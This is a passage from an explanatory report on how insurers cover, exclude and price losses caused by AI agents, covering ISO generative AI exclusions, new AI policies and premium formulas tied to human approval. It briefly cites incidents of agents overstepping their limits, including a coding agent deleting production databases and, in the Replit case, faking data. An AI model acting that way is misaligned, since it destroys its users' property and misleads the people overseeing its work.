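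By 28 August, six weeks after the first disclosure, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, Claims Journal reported. Most insurers were clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and only some were discussing new exclusions. QBE's head of cyber said the company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", so a conventional cyber incident remains covered even if AI caused it. Beazley said it was developing new cover. Neither Lloyd's as a whole nor any major reinsurer appears to have issued a statement about the intrusions.

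Publicity can therefore reach insurers quickly, even without a claim. But none of the executives said that their company had raised a price or would require customers to limit what their agents may do. They were discussing who pays after an agent causes a loss, partly because insurers have few past claims to work from, which makes these risks hard to price.

### Losses that insurers may already be paying for

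Some AI losses probably reach insurers without making the news. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. The survey doesn't show how many of these losses led to claims or how many involved an agent.

A loss "linked to AI" can occur without any mistake by an agent. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate executives at the engineering firm Arup, and an employee in Hong Kong transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, to accounts they controlled. The loss is large enough to matter to an insurer, but a person made the payment. An underwriter who learned from this case would worry about relying on a clerk's judgement and might even prefer software that checks the recipient's account.

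Denied claims are harder to find. According to another National Law Review article, an insurer could deny a claim even without an AI exclusion by arguing that the injury wasn't an accident because the company deployed the AI deliberately, that the mistake falls under the exclusion for professional services, or that a cyber policy covers attacks and not bad output. The article doesn't name a company whose claim failed on these grounds. Insurers may also be paying for agents' mistakes without noticing, since Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent coverage in March 2026. For example, if an agent takes down a server, a claims handler can pay for the day's lost business and record it as an ordinary outage.

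### What the counts measure

Lawsuits are easier to count than claims. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. For their own analysis, they took a George Washington University database, removed duplicates and kept only suits about generative AI, which left 173 from 2023 to 2025. The two counts evidently cover different sets of suits, and neither shows what anyone paid. The suits that could cost most include wrongful death cases, which Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. The wrongful death cases they cite concern chatbots, so they would raise the price of insuring an AI company more than that of insuring a refund agent.

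Trout and colleagues built the two indices mentioned earlier, of AI incidents and AI use, to find out whether AI is failing less often per use, much as road safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. The incident index has four sources:

- entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports and voluntary submissions
- OpenAI's disclosures about content it moderated or reported to the authorities
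- Anthropic's disclosures about accounts it banned and content it reported
- lawsuits from the university database.

Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. They divided each series by its 2023 value so that such different quantities could be averaged. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so incidents per use had fallen by about 80% since 2023.

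Trout and colleagues then repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two data series each time, and the ratio fell in all but one. In that one, the incident index included only the AI companies' own disclosures and rose 146-fold because much of the 2023 data was missing. The only comparison within a single company is less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by only about 12%.

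They call the incident index "a very noisy signal" because it mixes actual harm, misuse that a company stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will report more of it. Journalists may also stop covering failures as they become routine, which would make AI look safer than it is. With only three yearly figures, mostly about consumers, the index can't show how often agents fail inside businesses. It also doesn't measure insured losses, since it counts events such as Anthropic banning an account, in which no deployer loses money.

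Even if the 80% fall is real, an insurer selling yearly policies may face more incidents per customer. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 requests a year and makes one mistake in every 10,000, or ten a year. If its use and error rate then change in line with the two indices, it will make about 38 mistakes a year two years later. Whether the insurer pays more depends on how costly the mistakes are, which the index doesn't measure.

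### Why losses arrive late or not at all

Some agent failures go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues point out that a faulty agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results, whereas ordinary software might crash. For example, a refund agent that handles 600,000 refunds a year and overpays one in ten by $5 would cost a shop $300,000 a year, and few of the overpaid customers would complain.

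When someone does notice, the legal process takes time. The tribunal ruled against Air Canada on a small claim 15 months after the chatbot's mistake. At the doubling rate given earlier, the length of task a coding agent can finish alone grows about thirteenfold in that time. Yearly renewal adds to the delay. Suppose an agent makes a costly mistake in March 2026, the victim sues in October, and the parties settle in the summer of 2027. If the policy renews each January, the first renewal at which the insurer knows the final cost is January 2028. It can react earlier, because insurers set money aside for open claims, but only using an estimate.

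Many cases settle out of court, so the public record is incomplete. The insurer that pays knows the amount but has little reason to share it with competitors, who could use it to set their own prices. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that insurers have sometimes also helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They doubt that AI developers will ever voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputation, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some reports of this kind, but much of the data will go only to regulators.

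Public databases fill part of the gap, but they contain mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data and received a refund. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, which draws on The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), also describes a loss of production data. An underwriter who relied on these records would count the case as a total loss.

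Underwriters can ask customers how well they manage AI risk, but the answers may be too optimistic. Nearly half of the Lloyd's Market Association members who responded to a survey said their policyholders manage AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues accept that underwriters may have picked the better-run companies, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

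One proposal is for insurers to pool their records in a shared database, including the size of each loss, its root cause and, where available, the agent's logs. The preliminary list of fields has no entry for what the agent was allowed to do alone or whether a person had to approve the action. The logs might show this, but only if the policyholder kept them and the insurer asked for them.

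## Which agent losses insurers exclude and which they cover

Insurers can change policy wording without good records of the losses agents cause, and many prepared to do so in 2026. Depending on the policy, the same agent mistake can fall under silent coverage, an exclusion or affirmative coverage.

### One lawsuit under three wordings

Suppose a shop's AI refund agent wrongly concludes that a customer is a fraudster and, without asking anyone, emails a warning to the online marketplace where she sells goods. The marketplace closes her account, she sues the shop for defamation, and the shop settles for $300,000. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance normally covers defamation as part of "personal and advertising injury." The shop's policy has a $25,000 retention and a $1 million limit.

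| Wording of the policy | Insurer pays | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on AI | $275,000, if it doesn't contest the claim | $25,000 |
| Excludes generative AI | Nothing | $300,000 |
| Names AI and covers it in full | $275,000 | $25,000 |
| Names AI but caps AI losses at $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The last row is a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss. National Law Review reports that some insurers now apply sublimits to AI.

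Silent and affirmative coverage can pay the shop the same amount, but the insurer behaves differently before the loss. Under the silent policy, it charged nothing extra for the agent and probably never asked what the agent could send without human review. The shop paid the same premium as a competitor whose clerk reads every outgoing email. An insurer that names agents in its policy has an opportunity to ask about them, though it may not.

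Most agent losses still fall under silent coverage. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90% in March 2026, but that figure is necessarily rough, because an insurer that never asked about agents can't add up what it has promised to pay for them. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, likewise described a market in September that was split on coverage and had no clear standard. Silent coverage also grows without anyone selling it, because each policyholder that starts using an agent adds to its insurer's risk without paying for it. Business spending on advanced AI models rose by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues.

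### What the exclusions remove

Most US insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurers choose which customers' policies include them. Some have written their own exclusions.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
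|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |
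| Philadelphia Insurance | Technology errors and omissions, cyber | Content created for a third party with generative AI while performing services |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Claims involving the policyholder's use of generative AI in any way |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents, explains that ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The definition depends on what a system can produce, not on what it did or whether a person approved it. A chatbot that answers questions and an agent that sends money both qualify because both run on a language model. An older fraud-scoring program that blocks payments on its own might not, since it produces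 only a number, though a court could call that a "response". CG 40 47 could therefore remove cover for a drafting tool even if a clerk checks every sentence, while leaving cover in place for an older system that acts without human approval.

Some insurers' definitions mention agents. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that a growing number of filings list autonomous agents alongside large language models and image generators. These insurers exclude all three, so naming agents separately makes no difference to a company deciding whether to require approval for an agent's actions. The definitions also treat a company's internal AI tools the same as services it buys from others.

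The phrase "arising out of" extends the exclusions. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. CG 40 47 could remove cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. The broker Gallagher similarly warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply when AI is only one contributing factor, or when a vendor or consultant used it. On this reading, the shop still has no cover if a clerk rewrites half of the agent's letter before sending it.

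Berkley's wording is broader still. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an analysis by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints the clause in full. The clause excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent, as in the Air Canada case. It also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, which would include a deepfake call like the one that deceived Arup's employee. A company could therefore lose cover without using any AI itself. Berkley even excludes claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures or training, so a company would not regain cover by improving its oversight of agents.

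Philadelphia's exclusion is narrower. If a software firm's refund agent writes a misleading reply to its client's customer, the reply is probably "content", so the exclusion probably applies. If the agent sends $150,000 to a fraudster, the firm can argue that a payment isn't content.

The ISO forms change very little for the loss a refund desk should fear most, which is money sent to the wrong people. General liability insurance covers injury, damage and defamation suffered by others, and never covered the shop's own lost money. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, finds that many deployers lack cover for financial loss, defamation and data disclosure caused by AI output. Exclusions in professional, technology and cyber policies, where wording varies most, matter more to these deployers than the ISO forms.

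The lawsuits behind the exclusions help explain why no exclusion mentions autonomy. According to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal (2026), patent infringement made up 11.9% of AI-related suits, copyright infringement 11.2%, and injuries such as privacy violations 10.2%. Having a person approve every output of an image generator wouldn't have prevented a copyright claim over its training data. This record gives insurers good reason to worry about AI in general but little reason to single out agents.

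### The insurers' case for leaving AI out

Insurers who exclude AI have a reasonable argument, because an underwriter who can't estimate a loss can't set a price for covering it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". On this view, a shop is better off with a general liability policy that leaves out its AI agent than with no policy at all. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley also warned that chatbots and agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

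Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI, doesn't blame insurers either. An insurer is "not a charity", she said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She complains that exclusions have arrived faster than the cover that should replace what they remove.

Brokers, who have to explain the gaps to customers, are less sympathetic to broad exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He called for a more nuanced approach. Doyle has a financial interest, since brokers earn money by placing cover, but he is right that a clause excluding every claim that involves some AI is hard to apply when ordinary office software contains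 AI.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was no leading court case on the exclusions as of July 2026. She expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions policies and directors and officers policies. Courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer. National Law Review suggests that definitions broad enough to include predictive text could be challenged as ambiguous, so the widest exclusions may be among the hardest to enforce.

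### How many policies contain an exclusion

Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry a generative AI exclusion. In most US states, an insurer must submit a new form to the regulator before using it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, searched those submissions and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. That is the figure most often quoted, and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) appears to treat it as a number of policies, though it is a number of filing records.

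A record can correspond to any number of policies. An insurer that files the same exclusion in 45 states for two types of policy creates 90 records, even if no customer has lost cover yet. If it then adds the exclusion to every general liability policy it renews in Texas, one record could represent thousands of affected customers. The data also leave out most of the surplus lines market, where specialist insurers sell unusual cover with fewer controls on wording, so actual exclusion activity is probably higher.

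Filing a form doesn't commit an insurer to using it. Big “I” calls filing a "back-pocket tool" and gives several reasons to file early, including that some states treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't object in time. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and presented its filing as a request for flexibility.

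Regulators approved over 41% of the AI exclusions that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026 and rejected less than 1%, according to Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings. The rest were presumably pending or filed in states that don't require explicit approval. Regulators' reasons for rejection included overly broad language, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, conflict with new state AI laws, and wording that relieved the insurer of its duty to defend the policyholder in court. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

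Insurers have applied the forms more slowly than predicted. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. He co-founded Testudo, which sells AI cover and stood to gain if he was right. In April 2026 a Marsh executive told Business Insurance (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*) that the market had been restrained about both exclusions and affirmative wording. In July Lam didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms he had helped to write. Gallagher expected no market-wide change of wording without a surge in claims or lawsuits, according to a report covered in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*.

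Some businesses certainly have generative AI exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy, and its wording almost exactly matches the Hamilton form. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies by November 2026. The available evidence suggests that most policies still didn't address AI in late 2026, but a growing minority did. That could change quickly, because policies usually run for a year and nearly every general liability customer will have renewed at least once between January 2026 and early 2027.

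### What a business can buy instead

Customers whose insurers exclude AI have to look elsewhere for cover. When ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies, separate cyber insurance was already on sale. Trades Coverage found no comparable AI cover for contractors from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. Other businesses have more choice, mostly from startups and specialists.

| Seller | What it covers | Terms and backing |
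|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Mistakes by AI models | Limits of up to $50 million; Munich Re carries the risk |
| Armilla | Certain losses from AI | On sale by May 2025; Lloyd's coverholder |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Mistakes by AI agents | Runs its own audit, which may earn better terms |
| Testudo | Claims by third parties over AI errors, defamation, copyright, injury, damage and data disclosure | Planned launch at the end of 2025; claims-made; Lloyd's coverholder; refuses AI developers |
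| Harbor | Risk that remains after it monitors agents and blocks bad actions | Raised $10 million in October 2026 and plans to put its own money behind the risk |
| Policy for small US businesses | Loss when AI exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval | On sale from January 2027 |

The table shows how differently sellers define what they insure. Testudo's list of covered claims closely follows the ISO exclusions, so a shop could buy back much of the coverage its general liability insurer had removed. The policy should pay in the defamation example. But it covers claims by other people, so it wouldn't reimburse a shop whose agent sent $150,000 to a fraudster, unless someone else suffered the loss and sued.

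Testudo also refuses companies that build AI systems, including by modifying a general model, because it considers them covered by technology errors and omissions insurance. So the shop can buy the policy, but the firm that built its refund agent can't. According to Big “I”, Testudo promises not to conduct invasive, time-consuming audits. This makes the policy easier to sell, but gives the insurer less chance to find out whether anyone approves what the agent does.

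The small-business policy comes closest to addressing autonomy, but it applies only if the business required its agent to get approval. A shop that lets its agent pay any refund would presumably have trouble claiming that the agent broke a rule. Unusually, a customer with stricter permissions gets broader cover. The wording could encourage shops to write limits down, but a written limit doesn't stop a payment unless the software enforces it.

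Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has the most ambitious plan. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs and stop bad actions before they happen, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If Harbor used all $10 million of its own money for claims, it could pay ten losses of $1 million each, so it would need an insurer or reinsurer behind it to cover larger customers.

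**Performance cover and liability cover.** Performance cover pays when an AI system performs worse than promised, while liability cover pays when someone has a legal claim. Hinton reports that Kenneally puts policies tied to measurable AI performance in the same tier of the market as policies that add an AI liability layer to cyber or technology cover. As an example of performance cover, suppose the company that built the refund agent guarantees that 98% of its decisions will be right. If the agent handles 10,000 requests in a quarter and gets only 95% right, it has made 300 more mistakes than promised. At an agreed $100 per mistake, the builder owes the shop $30,000, and an insurer that backed the guarantee reimburses the builder without any customer having to sue or anyone having to prove negligence.

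This kind of guarantee has a clear trigger, which helps both sides. It gives the builder a reason to improve the agent but gives the shop no reason to supervise it. If the contract measures the agent's proposals, a shop whose clerk corrects all 300 mistakes before any money leaves receives the same $30,000 as one whose agent made the bad payments. The unsupervised shop is left with an uncovered loss only if its mistakes cost more than $100 each. Liability cover depends on someone being harmed, so a clerk who stops a bad payment also prevents a claim, which gives the insurer at least some reason to care whether a clerk was there.

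Little is known about how many customers have bought these products. Trout and colleagues recommend that the NAIC and the Council of Lloyd's make insurers report the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the loss ratios, which suggests that regulators don't yet have this information. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies, and that the products on sale are usually narrow, with limits that can be low for the risk involved. She studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents and concluded that cover is weakest for harmful outputs, discrimination, influence on people, and autonomous actions. Companies that want cover for an agent's autonomous actions may therefore struggle to find a suitable policy.

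### Faults in the underlying model

An insurer that covers agents may still exclude losses that originate in the foundation model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, because so many businesses depend on the same few models. Co-author Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. The exclusion removes this accumulation risk while still allowing insurers to cover losses confined to a single business.

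The exclusion is much harder to apply to a real claim. Suppose a provider updates its model on Monday, and by Friday the shop's agent has overpaid customers by $150,000. The insurer would owe $125,000 if the shop had given the agent ambiguous instructions, and nothing if the new model was worse at reading order histories. Both could be true, because the new model may misread an instruction that the old one interpreted sensibly. A customer might also have found a trick that works on the new model, and the parties could then argue over whether the weakness was in the model or in the shop's failure to cap refunds.

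To sort this out, an investigator would need a record of the following:

- the version of the model that handled each request
- the shop's instructions and the data the agent looked up
- each action the agent took, and whether a person approved it
- whether other businesses had the same trouble that week

The shop or its software supplier may hold most of this, but only the model provider is likely to know about other customers, and the provider usually has no contract with the shop's insurer. Rerunning the old requests may not settle the matter, since a language model can give different answers to the same request and the provider may have withdrawn the earlier version.

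US courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs can help the shop, at least in court. This gives the shop a perverse incentive to keep poor logs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, which would reduce this problem. A shop that must produce its log also has to show whether it had turned off approval.

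The more basic difficulty is that every language model makes mistakes. If "model failure" includes ordinary errors, the exclusion removes most of what an agent policy is supposed to cover. If it includes only defects the provider admits, the exclusion will rarely apply, because a provider facing lawsuits has little reason to admit them. The exclusion could instead apply only when the same fault causes losses at, say, 50 businesses within a week. This would address the insurer's worry about many claims at once and avoid arguments over the cause of a single loss. But the insurer would have to learn what happened at the other 49 businesses, and it might have to pay or refuse the first claims before it knew.

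A shop can't repair the provider's model, but it can limit the damage. A daily cap of $5,000 on refunds would have kept the loss to $25,000 over five days, whatever caused it. If the shop knows that its insurer won't pay for the provider's faults and that its contract with the vendor limits what it can recover, it has more reason to set a cap. The exclusion would then restrain the agent even though the shop had done nothing wrong.

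### Whether an exclusion makes a deployer more careful

By Shavell's reasoning, an exclusion should make a deployer more careful because it leaves the loss with the company that can prevent it. AI Central claims that the insurance industry could regulate AI faster than any government. Exclusions are the industry's quickest tool because an insurer can add one at the next renewal without collecting claims data or testing an agent.

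This works only if the deployer knows about the exclusion and can pay for the loss. The earlier refund example shows how much both conditions matter. A large loss costs $2 million, and approval lowers its yearly chance from 3% to 0.5%. Assume the shop bears the first $100,000 when insured and its premium doesn't depend on approval.

| Situation | Part of the loss the shop expects to bear | Value of approval to the shop per year |
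|---|---|---|
| Insured | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Excluded, but the shop doesn't know | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Excluded, and the shop knows but has only $200,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Insured for the first part, excluded in a higher layer, and the shop knows | $1 million | $25,000 |
| Excluded, and the shop knows and can pay | $2 million | $50,000 |

If approval costs $40,000 a year, only a shop that has money to lose and has read its policy carefully will pay for it. The exclusion can at most restore the incentive a shop would have without insurance, and it does that only for this kind of shop.

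The fourth row matters because insurers are starting with the policies that sit above a company's main policy. Big “I” reports that insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for these umbrella and excess policies. In the example, the main policy pays $1 million above the retention, and the excluded layer would have paid the other $900,000. A company in this position is still insured for ordinary mistakes and has to worry mainly about large ones. This resembles Shavell's partial cover, except that the policyholder bears the top of the loss as well as the bottom. It gives a large company a reason to limit an agent that could cause a catastrophe, if its risk manager knows about the exclusion.

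Many companies apparently haven't noticed these exclusions. Kenneally told Hinton in November 2026 that companies had "unbeknownst to them, lost protections" they assumed they had, often without notice. Lucas reported the same month that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their cover. In June, *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* (Recamara, 2026) had reported that most business owners didn't know about the ISO exclusions. These reports are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. Kenneally's company would profit from the problem she describes. The Gallagher survey that Recamara covers found that 94% of 1,000 business owners worried that their insurance might not cover some loss, but that could be any kind of loss, and the survey doesn't show how many owners had an AI exclusion or had missed one.

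Firms, especially small ones, are still likely to be unaware of the exclusion. Rosanes notes that large construction companies employ risk managers who watch insurers' filings, while smaller contractors depend on their brokers. Brokers have a reason to warn customers, who may blame them if they discover the gap after a loss. Big “I” tells its members to compare every form and edition date at renewal, partly to avoid errors and omissions claims. A small shop could learn about the exclusion from its broker without reading the policy, but the person who signs the renewal may not be the one who sets the refund agent's permissions.

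Large companies can also negotiate to have the exclusion removed or narrowed. Haynes Boone notes that insurance policies are negotiable, and a company that pays a large premium has more leverage. McMullin told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. If the largest customers get the exclusions removed, they will mostly apply to small firms, which are the least likely to read them and the least able to pay for a large loss.

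Even a company that reads the exclusion and can pay for its losses learns little from it about how much autonomy to give its agent. Under CG 40 47 or the Berkley wording, a shop that has a clerk approve every email loses the same cover as one that lets its agent send anything. Either shop can regain cover only by giving up AI in that part of its business or finding another insurer. The $50,000 in the table comes only from the shop's own estimate that approval prevents losses. If the shop thinks its agent is safer than it is, the insurer won't correct it, because an insurer that has excluded the loss has no reason to investigate the agent or record what went wrong.

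Big “I” reports that Insuraviews expects insurers to split AI exclusions into blanket exclusions and ones that restore cover for AI use the customer has disclosed and can audit. The second kind would give deployers a specific way to get cover, but it would probably favour good records over human approval. A shop whose agent pays refunds alone and logs each payment could meet the audit requirement, while a shop whose clerk approves payments by phone and keeps no record could fail it.

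## Whether premiums depend on how much an agent may do alone

A blanket exclusion treats supervised and unsupervised agents alike, but an insurer that covers agents can charge different premiums for the two. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any insurer does, because none appears to have published a price list for agent cover. Sellers' disclosures suggest that most premiums depend on a customer's size, industry and type of AI use, and not on who approves the agent's actions.

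### What sellers disclose about prices

Harbor's range of 1% to 5% of the sum insured equals $10,000 to $50,000 per million dollars of cover. AgentInsured, an unsigned website about insurance for AI agents, gives a price of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for a $5 million limit, or $3,000 to $9,000 per million. This is below Harbor's entire range, perhaps partly because higher limits usually cost less per million. According to AgentInsured, the main influences on price are autonomy, the scope of the deployment, certification and sector. If an insurer confirmed this, it would be the most direct evidence that premiums depend on autonomy, but the site describes its figures as "illustrative market observations, not guaranteed quotes".

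Sellers who speak on the record say more about how they set prices than about the prices themselves. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote within an hour. The quote depends on the model's provider, what the customer uses the model for, and the customer's business in general. He didn't mention approval steps or permissions, and an hour leaves little time to check them. Premiums may still partly reflect how much an agent is allowed to do alone if Testudo charges more for an agent that pays refunds than for one that drafts replies.

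Technology companies can also add AI cover to an ordinary tech E&O policy. Insurers price these policies on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. In that article, Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber MGA, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Pricing on headcount could even lower premiums for companies that give agents more autonomy, since a company that replaces ten refund clerks with an agent has ten fewer employees.

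Specialist insurers examine the AI itself. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before it agrees to insure them and refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis. Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company planned "pricing that reflects how safe the system is". According to Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are. These methods could lower the price for a more reliable agent, but a simulation of the agent alone doesn't show whether a clerk checking its work would have caught its errors.

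Autonomy appears more clearly in what some policies cover. Armilla covers an agent's failure to escalate a decision to a person when it should have. The small-business policy from the cyber insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, covers actions taken without a required approval and can also pay for misdirected transactions and runaway AI usage charges. National Law Review gives no price for it, so it isn't clear whether a business that requires more approvals would pay less.

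A business that lets its agent make changes, and not just write text, may also get less cover for the same premium. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the agent had valid credentials, so a cyber policy that requires an intruder might not pay. The reduced cover can restrain only businesses that have noticed it.

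Without published premiums, a shop choosing its agent's settings can't see how autonomy affects its premium. To find out, it would have to ask for two quotes, one with a clerk approving refunds and one without. A broker could arrange this fairly easily, and a few dozen such pairs would largely settle whether premiums depend on approval steps. For now, the claim that they do is mostly a forecast. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts only that premiums "may increasingly depend" on permission controls and approval thresholds.

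### A formula for pricing agents

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing agents, which they describe as schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Their wider warnings are dismissed by some people in the industry as overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). But the formula is ordinary insurance arithmetic and doesn't depend on those warnings. The table applies it to the earlier refund desk example, using invented numbers.

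| Term | What it measures | How the insurer could estimate it | Refund desk without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of one incident | Costs of past incidents, including similar ones without AI, and deliberate attempts to make the agent do its worst | $2 million |
| Probability | Chance of an incident each time the business uses the agent | Tests of the agent under normal conditions | 1 in 3 million refunds |
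| Exposure | Amount of use | Revenue or company size, or ideally metered AI use | 90,000 refunds a year |
| System specification | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | Questions about autonomy, oversight and technical controls | 1.0 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the cost of errors in that industry | Comparison of industries, such as finance and retail | 1.0 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that could hit many customers at once | Scenarios, with great uncertainty | 1.0, assuming the policy excludes such losses |
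| Profit margin | Share of the premium left after claims | The insurer's own target | 40%, including expenses |

The first three terms give an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Dividing by 0.6 gives a premium of $100,000, the same as in the earlier example.

Autonomy affects several of these terms. A daily cap on refunds lowers the severity of a loss, since even an agent under a fraudster's control can't pay out more than the cap. A clerk who rejects bad payments lowers the probability of a loss. The formula accounts for autonomy most directly in the system specification. For this term, Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets, how open-ended its job is, and whether it works with other agents.

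They suggest checking that the staff in charge can explain practices such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: handle input from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The refund agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' emails, looks up their orders and sends them money. If a clerk has to make each payment, the agent may comply.

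How much approval lowers the premium depends on which term the insurer uses to reflect it. If the insurer put the effect of approval into the probability term, the shop's premium would fall from $100,000 to $16,700, as in the earlier example. If it instead treated approval as a safeguard that earns a discount, the saving could be much smaller. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance, which would save the shop up to $25,000 or about $40,000, less than the $60,000 a year it spends on approval.

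### Using tests instead of claims

Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate the probability of a loss from tests because claims records are scarce and soon out of date. Tests also measure the particular agent, which matters because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates.

Critics doubt that tests can do this job. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Proeve adds that an agent's error rate varies with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business. An insurer would need to show that test scores predict how often losses happen and how much they cost, which he hasn't seen anyone do publicly. He is also wary of relying on questions about human oversight, because cyber insurance customers often ticked "yes" to security measures they hadn't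 properly installed.

An insurer doesn't need to predict losses exactly, however, to offer a discount for human approval. It mainly needs to know what share of the agent's errors a person would catch, which a test of the agent alone can't measure. Trout and colleagues would ask for "override rates", meaning how often reviewers overrule the agent. Suppose tests suggest that the agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, but the clerk who approves refunds rejects only one in 1,000. The clerk is then catching at most a tenth of the errors, and approval should earn only a small discount. If the clerk rejects one in 110, the discount should be much larger, provided most of the rejections are correct. Comparing the two rates would also identify clerks who approve everything without reading it.

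### Pricing each job from the agent's log

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set a price for insuring each job the agent does. They argue that a business should automate a task when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. Their unit of insurance, the "customer-task-trace episode", combines the customer, the kind of task, and the trace, which is a log of the agent's messages and tool use during the job. They price all three together because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank.

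Their method scores each action in the log on five properties:

- irreversibility: how hard it is to undo
- blast radius: how many files, records or people it could affect
- uncertainty: how unreliable the agent's choice is likely to be
- timing: when it happens during the job
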